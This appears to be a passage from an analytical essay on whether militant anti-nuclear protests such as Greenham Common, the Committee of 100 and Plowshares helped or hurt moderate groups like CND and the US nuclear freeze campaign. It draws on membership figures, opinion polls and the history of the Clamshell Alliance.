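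Junor was partly writing about Cruisewatch, a network that CND set up in March 1984 to follow missile convoys leaving the base on exercises. Men could join because it worked outside the camp. McDonald says it tracked every convoy and embarrassed the government, which had said the missiles would "melt into the countryside". But Cruisewatch relied on the Greenham women's cooperation, and many of them thought CND was taking over their work and favouring the Cruisewatch activists.

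The camp was also part of the women's movement, where some people thought it too conventional. *Breaching the Peace*, a 1983 collection of radical feminist essays, objected to the baby clothes on the fence and to women presenting themselves as worried mothers, and treated the camp as a sign that feminism was weakening. So the chair of CND could see the protest as an "extreme wing" while some feminists saw it as a retreat, which fits Haines's point that radicalism depends on the audience.

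As the camp grew, the groups at its different gates took up other causes, including violence against women, conditions in prisons, uranium mining in Namibia and nuclear testing in the Pacific. CND's membership figures can show only whether the camp helped or harmed a moderate organization that many of the women had chosen to stay out of, not whether the camp succeeded by its own standards.

CND eventually borrowed the camp's methods. In the autumn of 1984 it backed a small Christian peace camp for men and women at Molesworth, the other British cruise missile base, and asked in a leaflet whether this was "the second Greenham". At Easter 1985 Kent tried to cut through the Molesworth fence in front of the police. Later that year CND elected Meg Beresford, an admirer of the Greenham women, to succeed him. McDonald argues that CND also learned from the Greenham women to connect nuclear weapons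 with poverty, colonialism and women's lives.

If CND's general secretary was cutting fences himself, readers had less reason to see CND as the respectable alternative to the militants. The militants may have influenced CND mainly by making it more like them, which the usual definition of a radical flank effect doesn't cover.

Relations were still difficult in March 1987, when 22 women occupied *Sanity*'s office because they believed CND had ignored allegations of rape at the Molesworth camp. The magazine then published a long account of the allegations and of CND's failings. A few months later, the Greenham women fell out among themselves over accusations of racism, which set Yellow Gate, the camp at the main entrance, against most of the other gates. Many long-standing campers left, and McDonald thinks the dispute did the camp more harm than the arrests, the winters or the press had.

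### CND's growth and the missile decision

CND grew enormously in the years when Greenham was famous, but the timing alone does not show that the camp caused the growth. The table combines national membership figures from McDonald and from Kate Hudson, a former general secretary of CND. The two disagree about which year membership peaked.

| Year | CND's national membership | Main events |
|---|---|---|
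| 1979 | About 4,300 | NATO decides to deploy the missiles |
| 1982 | About 50,000 | The camp excludes men; first encirclement in December |
| 1983 | 75,000 | Human chain; missiles arrive; second encirclement |
| 1984 | 90,000 to 100,000 | CND starts Cruisewatch and its Molesworth campaign |
| 1985 | 92,000 to over 100,000 | Kent tries to cut the Molesworth fence |

About half of the growth, 46,000 new members, came by the end of 1982. The first encirclement took place less than three weeks before then, so it can explain almost none of that increase. The camp existed for part of this period but was much less well known.

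CND was growing quickly before the camp began. Hudson describes hundreds of new members joining every week in late 1980, and more than 80,000 people came to its Trafalgar Square rally that October. In October 1981, when the camp was only a few weeks old, about 250,000 people demonstrated in London. Around the same time, 250,000 marched in Bonn and hundreds of thousands in Rome. The women at Greenham can't have produced those crowds, but NATO's decision affected all three countries. The Independent adds a purely British cause, the Thatcher government's decision to buy Trident missiles for the country's submarines.

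The case that Greenham helped CND is stronger from 1983 onwards. James Hinton, a veteran CND campaigner, called the first encirclement the peace movement's most effective single action of the decade. Beresford told CND's executive in 1984 that, according to research, the camp had done more than any other activity to "awaken public concern about Cruise". She was arguing for closer ties with the women, and people could be concerned about cruise without joining CND. But men, and women who did not want to camp, would naturally have turned to CND if newspaper coverage of Greenham made them worried about the missiles.

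A newspaper reader would have had reasons besides Greenham to join CND in 1983. Britain held a general election in June at which nuclear weapons were a major issue, CND brought perhaps 400,000 people to Hyde Park in October, and the cruise missiles arrived in November. The decision to deploy the missiles probably accounts for most of CND's revival, and Greenham for some unknown part of the growth after 1982.

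Membership figures give little support to the fear that the camp's bad press was driving people away from CND. According to Hudson, membership rose by about 15,000 between 1983 and 1984, just after the tabloids had turned on the women. It might have risen faster without the camp, especially among people who believed the Sun's coverage.

A campaign can also lose activists without its membership total falling. Romalis, who joined a Greenham support group in London in 1983 and later interviewed its members, found that several had come to the camp through CND. Some had left CND because they thought it was hierarchical and run by men, while others thought the camp gave CND a focus it badly needed. A third group remained CND members but no longer took part in it, and spent their weekends at Greenham.

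## What opinion polls show about the sit-downs and the peace camp

Most people in Britain never joined CND, so its membership figures can't show whether militant protest put them off disarmament. Opinion polls can help, but pollsters usually asked about the weapons and seldom about the protesters. The polls therefore mostly measure support for the cause, and CND could have become more or less popular without the results changing.

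### Support for unilateral disarmament, 1954 to 1968

Polls put support for unilateral disarmament at 24 percent in 1954, 20 percent in 1960, 15 percent in 1963 and 16 percent in 1964, but the pollsters asked different questions, so the results are hard to compare. The apparent decline between 1960 and 1963 is therefore weak evidence that the Committee of 100 lost public support. Rai's table in *Bruce’s Tribe* gives the wording of each question, taken from a 1989 study by the politics professor Hugh Berrington, and also includes a Gallup poll from April 1958.

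| Date | Pollster | Opinion | Percent agreeing | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1954 | Gallup | "We should not use atomic weapons in any circumstance" | 24 | Before CND |
| April 1958 | Gallup | Britain should give up its H-bomb without waiting for America | 25 | Two months after CND's launch |
| April 1960 | Gallup | "Give up nuclear weapons entirely" | 20 | Six months before the Committee of 100 |
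| May 1963 | Gallup | "Give up nuclear weapons entirely" | 23 | A month after the Spies for Peace |
| July 1963 | NOP | Britain should give up its independent deterrent | 24 | A month before the test ban treaty |
| August 1963 | Butler and Stokes | Britain should have "nothing to do with nuclear weapons under any circumstances" | 15 | The month of the treaty |
| July 1964 | NOP | Britain should give up its independent deterrent | 16 | Three months before a general election |
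| June 1968 | Gallup | Agree with people who want Britain to give up nuclear weapons | 38 | Four months before the Committee dissolved |

The two Gallup polls of April 1960 and May 1963 are the most useful, because they used the same wording and were taken before and after the Committee's mass sit-downs. Support rose from 20 to 23 percent. If each poll questioned about 1,000 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of less than one point to a rise of nearly seven. The uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, since polls are rarely perfect random samples, but a big loss of support between those dates looks very unlikely.

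The 15 percent figure comes from a stricter question, which David Butler and Donald Stokes asked only a month after NOP had found 24 percent in favour of giving up the deterrent. The British Election Study has asked voters a very similar question since 1964. *The 'ultimate insurance' or an 'irrelevance' for national security needs* (Clements and Thomson, 2021) reports that between 83 and 90 percent wanted to keep nuclear weapons in some form in the decades before 1997. Support for abolition therefore never exceeded about 17 percent on that question, even when CND was at its largest. The low figure in 1963 was probably due more to the question than to the Committee.

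The fall in NOP's figure from 24 to 16 percent is more likely to be real. But it happened between July 1963 and July 1964, more than a year after the Committee held its last mass sit-down in central London in March 1962, so the test ban treaty is a more likely cause than the sit-downs. Some people may also have been giving their opinion of the Labour leader, Harold Wilson, because the 1963 question, which the political scientist Ben Clements quotes, began with the statement that Wilson had promised to run down the deterrent.

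By June 1968 the figure was 38 percent, although CND had only about 3,000 national members and the Committee was about to dissolve. The figure had doubled because Gallup had asked a question more favorable to the movement.

### Did support fall while the Committee was active?

Accounts of the Committee nevertheless repeat that support for unilateral disarmament fell in the years when it was most active. Their source is a single page of William Snyder's 1964 book *The Politics of British Defense Policy, 1945–1962*. Figures attributed to the same book show that from 1955 to 1962, between 19 and 33 percent of people disapproved of Britain making nuclear weapons. Disapproval could have fallen substantially after 1960, but the range doesn't show when the high and low points came. Disapproving of making nuclear weapons is also different from wanting Britain to give up the ones it already had.

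Gallup's polls show little sign that support for giving up nuclear weapons entirely fell. Support was 20 percent in April 1960, and Peace News reports that Gallup's other polls between 1960 and 1963 gave similar results.

Support for giving up nuclear weapons does seem to have fallen among Labour supporters, but the fall began too early for the Committee to have caused it. *And Fight Again* (Hugh-Jones, 1960), a letter to the Spectator from a supporter of unilateral disarmament, cites a Gallup question that let people choose between giving up nuclear weapons, pooling them with NATO and making British ones. About 41 percent of Labour supporters chose giving them up in late 1959, 38 percent in July 1960 and only 24 percent that September. The Committee did not yet exist in September, and its first sit-down was five months away. Labour was already having its own public argument about the bomb.

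Even with monthly polls, it would have been hard to isolate the effect of the sit-downs, because so much else was happening at the same time. The Berlin Wall, the new Soviet tests, the Trafalgar Square sit-down and Labour's reversal all came between August and October 1961. If Gallup had found a ten-point fall between July and November, Collins could have blamed the sit-down and Gaitskell could have credited his own arguments, and the poll could not have shown who was right.

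Labour's reversal could well have reduced support by itself. Clements and Thomson cite research showing that people often follow their party's leaders on foreign policy and defence, which are remote from their daily lives. But this doesn't explain why NOP's figure fell in 1964, when Labour's leaders were again promising to run down the deterrent.

The effect of the international crises on opinion is harder to guess, because someone who feared a war might want Britain to get rid of its bombs or might be more anxious to keep them. During the Berlin crisis, according to Time, Gallup asked people whether they would rather be "Red than dead". Thirty-one percent chose being Red, 21 percent chose nuclear war, and the other 48 percent refused to answer.

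Public worry about nuclear weapons and agreement with CND seem to have moved separately after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Worry was at its lowest for years in spring 1963, yet Gallup's 23 percent reading comes from the same spring. People who agreed with CND may have felt less need to march. If so, the shrinking Easter marches are weak evidence that the movement had lost the argument with the public.

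The leading member who described the Committee as isolated from public opinion at the end of 1961 also called it "a rowdy show", according to CND. The public may have seen it that way too, but none of these polls included a question about the Committee, so they can't show whether that's true.

### Unilateral disarmament and cruise missiles in the 1980s

Pollsters repeated their questions more often in the second wave. The table shows the percentage in favour of unilateral disarmament on three of these repeated questions. The figures come from Rai's list, two confidential Conservative Party briefings, *Public Opinion Background Note 146* and *Public Opinion Background Note 149* (both 1983), and Ipsos' *Grenada, Lebanon and Nuclear Weapons*. The September 1982 figure is from a separate account of Marplan's polling.

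| Question | Earlier poll | Early 1983 | Later poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORI: get rid of British nuclear weapons "even if other countries keep theirs" | 23 (October 1981) | 23 (18 January) | 25 (28 October 1983) |
| Gallup: a good idea to give up nuclear weapons "whatever other countries decide" | 21 (September 1980) | 28 (28 January to 3 February) | 33 (August 1986) |
| Marplan: abandon nuclear weapons "no matter what other countries do" | 31 (September 1982) | 21 (10 to 12 January) | – |

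The ten-point fall in support between two Marplan polls is the best evidence that Greenham put people off. Women first encircled the base between the polls, on 12 December 1982. Among women, support for abandoning British weapons fell from 32 to 23 percent, according to Spare Rib, which took the poll figures from the Guardian.

But the other two companies, MORI and Gallup, found nothing similar. MORI's January figure was the same as in 1981, and Gallup's was higher than in 1980, though both series would have missed any rise during 1982 that had reversed by January. Marplan's own poll also makes a backlash against the women hard to believe. In the same January interviews, 61 percent disapproved of the decision to base cruise missiles in Britain and 27 percent approved. Among women, 67 percent disapproved. If the encirclement had put women off the movement's message, opposition to cruise should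 have fallen first, because that was what the protest was about.

That January result was unusually favourable to the protesters. Over the whole period from 1981 to 1984, Spare Rib found that about half of women opposed cruise, a third approved and one in six had no opinion. Men were slightly less likely to disapprove. Polls of both sexes together found a similar balance:

- RUSI's *Forty years on from the Greenham Common protests* puts opposition to American missiles at 59 percent in autumn 1981.
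- MORI found 54 percent against cruise and 36 percent in favour in January 1983, then 51 percent against and 43 percent in favour that October.
- Gallup polls found 50 percent disapproving in 1983 and 53 percent in 1984, according to NZPA-AFP's *Cruise opposition up*. CND commissioned the second of these.

Around the June 1983 election, NOP found 48 percent in favour of cruise missiles and 38 percent against. A few months later, it found 37 percent in favour and 47 percent against. The peace camp was there throughout, so its presence alone can't explain why opinion moved one way and then the other.

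Distrust of the United States is a more promising explanation. In January 1983, 93 percent of people told MORI that Britain should have joint control of any American cruise missiles based in the country, and only 2 percent would have left control to the Americans alone. In MORI's October poll, taken three days after American troops invaded Grenada, a Commonwealth country, 73 percent thought the United States would fire the missiles even if the British government objected. Someone could oppose cruise for this reason and still want Britain to keep its own bomb, which helps explain why opposition to cruise was roughly twice as common as support for unilateral disarmament.

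### What people thought of the Greenham women

A MORI poll on 18 January 1983, five weeks after the first encirclement, came close to measuring a radical flank effect directly. MORI asked whether the Greenham protest had made people more or less favourable to the campaign against cruise missiles. Thirty-one percent said more favourable, 14 percent said less, and 53 percent said it had made no difference. Among Conservatives, 20 percent were more favourable and 20 percent less, compared with 45 percent and 7 percent among Labour supporters.

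This result is weaker evidence for the militants than it looks. People are poor judges of what has changed their minds, and someone who already opposed cruise could answer "more favourable" to show approval of the women. If the protest had converted many people, opposition to cruise should have risen well above its earlier level. MORI found 54 percent opposed in the same poll, compared with 59 percent in autumn 1981, though the two polls may have used different wording. MORI also asked about the campaign against cruise as a whole, so the answers don't show what people thought of CND.

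Many of the 31 percent may have started to care more about an opinion they already held. Gallup polling suggests that interest in defence was growing at the time. When Gallup asked which of twelve topics politicians should concentrate on at the next election, the share choosing defence rose from 30 percent in December 1982 to 37 percent in January 1983, the largest rise for any topic. Coverage of Greenham may have contributed to this rise, but the Falklands war was also in the news that winter.

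The Greenham women were much less popular than their cause. *Public Opinion Background Note 153/157* (1983) reports a MORI poll for the Daily Express, conducted on 8 and 9 April, the week after CND's human chain. Although the camp excluded men, it was apparently less popular with women than with men. Fifty-eight percent of women had an unfavourable view of the protesters and 22 percent supported them, compared with 51 percent and 31 percent of men.

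Yet women were more opposed to the missiles than men. In MORI's January poll, 58 percent of women were against allowing cruise missiles into Britain. If that was still true in April, at least 16 percent of all women must have both opposed the missiles and disliked the protesters, and the real figure was probably higher. A moderate organization might hope to attract these women. They could have seen CND as a sensible alternative to the camp, or stayed away from CND because they associated it with the protesters. MORI's questions don't distinguish between these possibilities.

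In 1984, Spare Rib's interviewers questioned 41 women in Exmouth Market, a London shopping street near the magazine's office. About two thirds spoke well of the Greenham women, but most did not like the camp being women-only. Asked which kind of protest they would rather join, half chose something like CND, one in ten chose a women-only protest, and almost a third chose neither. About a third thought Greenham had made them more favourable or more attentive to disarmament.

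These answers show how a person could admire the camp and still prefer CND, but not how common that view was, because the sample was tiny, most of the women were under thirty, and the interviewers had picked the street for convenience.

MORI asked both of its Greenham questions before the Sun and the Express were at their most hostile to the camp, so the polls don't show whether the women were still helping the campaign against cruise missiles by the end of 1983. To find out, MORI would have needed to repeat its January question after the second encirclement, preferably alongside a question about CND.

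### How large an effect the polls could have missed

The wording of a poll question could change the results more than years of protest did. In 1985 CND commissioned a Gallup poll in which 46 percent opposed a defence policy that relied on the possible use of nuclear weapons. Lewis (1985), an opponent of CND, then paid Gallup to ask whether Britain should keep nuclear weapons as long as the Soviet Union had them, and only 26 percent said it should not. The following year, two similar Gallup questions found 33 percent support for unilateral disarmament in August and 44 percent in September. Berrington concluded that public attitudes to nuclear weapons were "fluid, ambivalent and contradictory".

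Even when pollsters repeat the same question, they can miss small changes. If MORI polled about 1,000 people in both October 1981 and October 1983, its figures fit anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 6. The larger experiments on radical flanks found that militants raised support for a moderate group by about 0.14 standard deviations. A change of that size would raise support from 23 percent to roughly 27 percent, and two polls of 1,000 people would detect it only about two-thirds of the time. A brief reaction to a single sit-down could also fade before the next poll.

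Fear of the new missiles could also have won people over while the protests put others off, leaving the total unchanged.

Attention to the issue changed far more than opinion did. RUSI reports that 30.1 percent of British adults named nuclear weapons as an important issue in 1983, 18.1 percent in 1987 and 1.5 percent in 1991. The protesters may have helped keep the issue prominent, but the arrival of the missiles and the 1983 election would have done so anyway, and the end of the Cold War would have made it less urgent regardless.

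Support for unilateral disarmament rose for a time, and MORI's figure reached 31 percent in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl nuclear accident. But on the British Social Attitudes survey's question, which offered a choice between unilateral and multilateral disarmament, support stayed between 19 and 28 percent from 1983 to 1989 and was 23 percent in 1994, according to Clements and Thomson. A lasting gain or loss of ten points would have shown up in Gallup's repeated question between 1960 and 1963, or in MORI's between 1981 and 1983.

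## The Plowshares movement and its distance from the nuclear freeze campaign

By 1984 nearly everyone in Britain had heard of the Greenham women, so the camp could affect what people thought of CND. In the United States, Plowshares activists went to prison for actions that much of the public never noticed. They illustrate that a radical flank can be too isolated to help or harm moderate organizations much.

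A militant protest can change someone's opinion of a moderate group, whether by comparison or by association, only if that person hears about the protest and connects it with the group. Suppose that 70 percent of Americans supported the nuclear freeze campaign, that one in ten heard about a Plowshares action, and that hearing about it raised their support by 0.14 standard deviations, as in the larger experiments. National support would rise by about half a percentage point, which is too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

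There is some evidence that few people noticed the Plowshares militants and that they had little to do with the freeze campaign, which would suggest that the two were isolated from each other. A poll that shows no change isn't evidence of isolation, since gains and losses in support can cancel out.

### From draft files to missile parts

The Plowshares movement grew out of Catholic protests against the Vietnam War. In October 1967 Philip Berrigan, then a priest, and three others poured blood on military draft files in Baltimore. The following May, Berrigan, his brother Daniel and seven others burned draft files in Catonsville, Maryland, in front of film crews. By one estimate, activists raided draft offices 53 times between 1968 and 1972.

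In September 1980 the Berrigans and six others entered a General Electric plant in King of Prussia, Pennsylvania, where the company made nose cones for nuclear warheads. They hammered on the nose cones and poured their own blood on equipment and blueprints. Then they knelt, said the Lord's Prayer and sang hymns before police arrested all eight.

The activists used hammers to act out the biblical line that gave the movement its name. The use of blood came from the draft protests, where Philip Berrigan had explained that it could stand for the blood of Christ. But in its press statement, the group also made a more ordinary political complaint, that General Electric took $3 million a day from the public in "an enormous larceny against the poor".

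The eight faced charges of burglary, conspiracy and criminal mischief. The sociologist Sharon Erickson Nepstad describes their defence in *Moral Witness and Political Instrumentality in U.S. Peace Movements*. It relied on the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders, which had established that international law forbids mass killing. The defendants argued that first-strike nuclear weapons had no purpose other than mass killing and were therefore illegal. A ruling that the weapons were illegal would have greatly helped other disarmament groups. The judge was not persuaded and imposed prison sentences of 18 months to ten years.

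Within months, a second group acted at a naval shipyard in Groton, Connecticut. Nepstad's *Religion and War Resistance in the Plowshares Movement* (2008) counted about 200 participants in nearly 80 actions since 1980, or roughly three a year. American participants typically received one to two years in prison, and some received as many as 18 years. Her later paper puts the total at nearly 100 actions in the United States, Europe and Australia. The groups abroad generally did not last as long, and some carried out only a handful of actions.

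### What Catholic readers wrote

Plowshares had a better chance of reaching Catholics than any other audience. Priests and nuns took part in its actions, its symbols were Catholic, and its activists wanted the church to abandon the teaching that some wars are just. In a 2008 study, the historian Penelope Adams Moon examined articles, editorials and letters to the editor in Catholic periodicals from the Vietnam War to the 1980s.

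According to Nepstad, Moon found significantly fewer articles and letters about Plowshares than about the draft board raids. The General Electric action set off some debate, but later actions drew less and less. Nepstad gives no totals, so the size of the drop is unclear.

The subject of readers' letters also changed. In the 1960s many readers objected to priests taking part in politics at all. One Baltimore woman wanted Philip Berrigan to say Mass, hear confessions and baptize babies, as thousands of other priests did without making headlines. By the 1980s most letters were about whether nuclear weapons were moral. Moon takes this as a sign that Catholics had come to accept protest as a legitimate expression of faith, even when they disagreed with the protesters. If the draft raids helped bring about this acceptance, they made things easier for milder Catholic protesters a decade later.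 But the church's reforms in the 1960s had also encouraged Catholics to engage with the world.

Several critics of the General Electric action took it as a call for the United States to disarm alone. A Philadelphia diocesan newspaper called that idea "politically naïve and possibly even immoral". In polls from the period cited in Kemper's *More Than a Freeze*, more than 80 percent of Americans wanted the superpowers to agree to stop making nuclear weapons, but 82 percent opposed unilateral U.S. disarmament. The campaign for a mutual freeze could therefore have lost much of its support if the public had thought it shared the Berrigans' aims.

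Moon suggests several reasons why Plowshares got so little attention in the Catholic press. The American bishops had already condemned nuclear deterrence in 1976, so a Catholic protest against the bomb was less shocking by 1980. Many bishops had also cut liberal newspapers to save money and given priests control over editing. And the Berrigans had a bad reputation among mainstream Catholics, Philip for secretly marrying a nun and Daniel for going into hiding after Catonsville. Moon thinks church officials may have limited coverage of the protests because they shared the Berrigans' view of the arms race but did not want to be associated with the brothers.

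If editors deliberately kept Plowshares out of their newspapers, moderates were isolating a radical flank. Many people in the Catholic peace movement already regarded the Berrigans as a liability, especially those who needed the bishops' support. Leaving Plowshares out would have protected the bishops from guilt by association, but it would also have deprived them of any benefit from being compared with a more radical group. Moon offers this only as a possibility, and confirming it would require editors' letters or minutes.

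The draft raids are also a demanding comparison for Plowshares. Conscription threatened readers' own sons, and American soldiers were dying in Vietnam every week, so almost any protest against the war could have drawn many letters to the editor. Comparing Plowshares with other anti-nuclear protests of the 1980s would be a fairer way to judge whether hammering on weapons no longer drew public attention.

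The bishops reached many more people. *Religious Elites and Public Opinion* (2009), a study of polling data, found that their 1983 pastoral letter against the arms race produced a "sharp but short-lived reaction" against military spending among American Catholics. The letter had the most effect on those with the strongest ties to the church. Plowshares had evidently not discredited the cause among these Catholics, though the polls can't show whether the letter would have had more or less effect without Plowshares.

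### Witness without politics

Nepstad accepts that Moon's explanations may be right but adds another. In her view, the Catholic Left lost its audience because it moved from combining moral witness with politics to practising moral witness almost alone. Her argument has roughly four steps:

1. The draft raids were new and shocking, and they also obstructed the war effort by destroying files that the government could not easily replace.
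2. Plowshares activists came to see their actions mainly as a matter of religious faithfulness, so they had little reason to change a method that wasn't getting results.
3. They also withdrew from groups that might have turned public interest into political pressure. Philip Berrigan left two religious peace organizations because he thought them too liberal and too unwilling to take risks.
4. As the activists repeated the same ritual with hammers and blood, it became routine and the public lost interest.

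The draft raiders also repeated themselves, and much more often, at around a dozen raids a year, but they varied their methods. In 1969, five women who had raided a Manhattan draft office appeared at Rockefeller Center the next day and threw confetti made from the shredded files. The raids also had a practical result that anyone could understand. A group in Chicago destroyed an estimated 50,000 files, which may have kept some men out of the war, although the army may have called up others instead.

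Nepstad compares the Catholic Left with Bayard Rustin, who organized the 1963 March on Washington and made the opposite choice. From the summer of 1965, Rustin largely kept quiet about Vietnam because he hoped that President Johnson would support a $100 billion programme against poverty. Many peace activists stopped trusting him, and he never got the programme. Nepstad concludes that movements do best when moral witnesses and political pragmatists work together. That seems sensible, but in both of the cases she chose, leaders went to an extreme and lost influence, so the cases don't show how movements fare when the two wings merely keep their distance.

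Meyer puts more weight on circumstances and less on changes in tactics. He argues that a few committed people are always protesting against nuclear weapons, and that large numbers join them mostly when experts and politicians disagree openly about policy. If Catholic readers were already losing interest in Plowshares in the early 1980s, this account would not easily explain why, because nuclear weapons were constantly in the news and the freeze campaign was growing fast. The cause must then have been something about Plowshares or the Catholic press.

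A later action also seems to have done little to help other peace groups. In 2012 three activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into the nuclear weapons complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. When a peace alliance marched to the same complex in 2023, Meyer found no more than a couple of dozen participants in the alliance's own photographs. The eleven-year gap makes this a poor test, but the break-in evidently didn't leave the alliance with a large following.

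### Faithfulness as the measure

Many Plowshares activists would object to being judged by their results. They often quote a letter from the monk Thomas Merton to a young Catholic activist, Jim Forest: "Do not depend on the hope of results." Merton told Forest that such work might achieve nothing, or even the opposite of what he wanted, and that he should concentrate on whether the work was right. Merton added that God might bring good out of it in ways Forest would never see.

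Merton died in 1968, so he was not defending Plowshares. He was also uneasy about the Catonsville raid, which he said had "frightened more than edified". Merton, then, did not think that indifference to results excused ignoring how an action affected other people.

Plowshares activists went to prison for acting on this belief. In 2002 three Dominican nuns hammered on a missile silo in Colorado and received sentences of 30 to 41 months. One of them, Carol Gilbert, said at the trial that she had known "this little hammer wasn't going to stop the Minuteman missile", but that she could tell God the missile was not there in her name.

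Nepstad (2004) argues in *Disciples and Dissenters* that theorists of protest are mistaken when they assume that activists choose tactics only for their political effect. Plowshares activists also chose tactics that fit their beliefs and challenged religious authorities. Their failure to pass a law or stop a missile is therefore weak evidence of whether they succeeded by their own standards.

This reply works better for an act addressed to God or to the activist's own conscience than for one meant to move other people. The Plowshares Eight hoped that news coverage would start a debate, and the Colorado nuns hoped to reach the conscience of the nation. By that standard, losing the audience was a failure. The reply also doesn't help a freeze organizer who wants to know whether the hammering will lose votes in Congress. Someone who puts faithfulness first could accept that it will and go ahead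 anyway.

### Moderates and radicals in the freeze campaign

The freeze campaign was itself divided, according to a 1990 book by David Meyer that Kretschmer summarizes in *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements*. The moderates kept to polite lobbying for gradual cuts in weapons spending so that elected officials would keep listening to them. The radicals wanted to change the whole conduct of war and defence, and used dramatic tactics such as breaking into secure areas to hammer on weapons and pour blood on them. As the two sides struggled for control, progress stalled and each came to distrust the other.

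The claim that radicals fought for control of the freeze campaign is hard to reconcile with Nepstad's description of Plowshares activists as having turned away from the wider movement. People who thought the campaign was hopelessly timid had little reason to fight for control of it. The word "radicals" probably covers two groups. Plowshares activists were few and mostly stayed outside the campaign, while older pacifist organizations stayed inside and pushed for broader demands. The campaign's best-documented disputes were about demands.

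According to *Calling to Halt*, a history of the freeze campaign, activists at a conference in Washington in March 1981 disagreed over whether a freeze was a worthwhile goal in itself or a first step towards challenging militarism in general, including American intervention in poorer countries. Randall Forsberg, who had drafted the freeze proposal, held the second view. Even so, the conference chose a narrow agenda and a slow strategy of public education, and Forsberg said she wanted the movement to be "very middle class".

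In California, the millionaire Harold Willens brought money and media consultants to the campaign for a statewide vote on the freeze. He advised Randy Kehler, the campaign's national coordinator and a veteran of the protests against the Vietnam War, to "scrap the 1960s retreads". Willens also got the campaign to delete a passage about spending the savings on social needs, since polls suggested that it might drive away close to 10 percent of voters. The freeze won by 52 percent to 48, so if the polls were even roughly right, the deletion may have decided the result.

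A moderate campaign can therefore lose votes by adopting radical demands, but this is not a radical flank effect. The freeze campaign could remove a sentence from its own proposal, but it could not control what the Berrigans did. There is little sign that voters held the Berrigans' actions against the campaign.

### The rally of 12 June 1982

The quarrel over demands nearly spoiled the campaign's best chance to show its strength. The United Nations was to hold a special session on disarmament in New York in June 1982, and peace groups formed the June 12 Coalition to organize a demonstration. Some members wanted to ask only for a freeze, which they thought they could win. Others called the event a "golden opportunity" to connect nuclear weapons with wider injustices. Radicals and moderates fought for control, and each side wanted credit for leading the movement.

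Patrick Lacefield, who was active in several member groups, thought the coalition ended up with too many issues. Its members could hold whatever positions they liked on Cuba, abortion or military spending, he argued, but one demonstration could emphasize only a few of them. He thought a freeze might be too narrow a goal for the whole movement but was the right choice for that day.

About 750,000 people came. The Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, the pacifist Fellowship of Reconciliation, and the Catholic peace group Pax Christi were among the organizers or sponsors. Kretschmer concludes that infighting among the leaders did not hold back the movement or its public support.

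The turnout supports this only partly. Most of the marchers had probably never heard of the dispute, so it gave them no reason to stay home. Lacefield, however, worried that the coalition would waste its opportunity by asking for too much at once, and turnout can't show whether it did. The size of the crowd does show that leaders can distrust each other deeply without driving away their supporters, at least while public concern is high.

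Newspapers praised the marchers as orderly and compared them favourably with the protesters of the 1960s. "It's not just the hippies and crazies anymore," one demonstrator told the New York Times. This looks like the comparison effect, but the militants who made the marchers look respectable belonged to an earlier movement. The freeze campaign may have had little to gain from Plowshares because Americans already had a vivid idea of unreasonable protesters.

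### Whether the freeze campaign needed a militant wing

The freeze campaign later did well without any obvious help from militants. In November 1982 about 18 million Americans voted on freeze proposals around the country, and 60 percent voted in favour. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 with 278 votes, but it was not binding, and members had attached many conditions. Within weeks Congress approved money for the MX, a new nuclear missile.

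*Calling to Halt* partly blames the campaign's moderation, arguing that the freeze had no militant wing capable of direct action, so politicians could adopt its language without giving it much in return. It evidently doesn't count Plowshares as such a wing, which is another sign of how far apart the two were. If this account is right, the distance did moderates some harm by depriving them of the leverage that a closer radical flank might have provided.

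The British experience gives some reason for doubt, because the cruise missiles arrived even though CND had the Greenham Common protesters alongside it. The American campaign also faced problems that militants could hardly have solved, including President Reagan's missile defence plan, announced in March 1983, and his re-election in 1984. Some people also dispute that the campaign failed. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* credits it with achieving its objectives by the early 1990s.

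Nobody seems to have asked Americans at the time whether Plowshares changed their view of the freeze campaign, so the evidence for a negligible effect is indirect. The freeze campaign was already spreading when the Plowshares Eight acted. Supporters in western Massachusetts had campaigned for a freeze through the summer of 1980, and voters in three districts there backed it by three to two that November, two months after the General Electric action. The campaign then grew for two more years while Plowshares activists kept going to prison. A small gain or loss in support could easily go unnoticed in this record, but a large loss looks unlikely.

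## The Clamshell Alliance and disputes over tactics inside one organization

The militants and moderates of the Clamshell Alliance belonged to one organization, unlike Plowshares and the freeze campaign, which were separate. For most of the Alliance's existence, neither side could do anything that the other firmly opposed.

The Alliance's experience doesn't fully apply to campaigns against weapons because it was fighting a nuclear power station. A utility company can go bankrupt, for example, and activists can stop a single plant without changing national policy. But both of the Alliance's wings wanted to stop the same reactors and disagreed mainly about how, which makes it easier to isolate the effects of a dispute over tactics. The two movements were also connected. NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*, written by a former Alliance staff member, partly credits the campaign against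 nuclear power with reviving the disarmament movement in the late 1970s.

### From mass arrests to a legal rally

The Alliance took its main tactic, site occupation, from Wyhl in West Germany. In 1975, 28,000 people forced their way onto the site of a planned nuclear plant there. Protesters stayed for more than a year, and the plant was never built. In Seabrook, New Hampshire, opponents of a planned nuclear plant had already tried regulators, the courts and a vote at a town meeting. When the federal government approved construction anyway in July 1976, activists founded the Alliance and began walking onto the site.

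The table combines figures from NH Radical History, Downey's *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (1986), and the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Clamshell Alliance campaigns against Seabrook Nuclear Power Plant, New Hampshire, 1976-1989*.

| Date | Protest | People taking part | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 1976 | First occupation | 200 to 600, including supporters | 18 |
| 22 August 1976 | Second occupation | About 200 on the site | About 180 |
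| 30 April 1977 | Third occupation | About 2,000 | 1,414 |
| June 1978 | Legal rally | About 20,000 | Very few |
| Early 1979 | Attempt to block delivery of a reactor vessel | No estimate | 183 |
| June 1979 | Legal rally | Several hundred | No figure |
| October 1979 | First attempt by the Coalition for Direct Action | 3,000 | None |
| May 1980 | Second attempt by the Coalition | 1,800 | No figure |
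| June 1989 | Protest against the plant's opening | No estimate | 687 |

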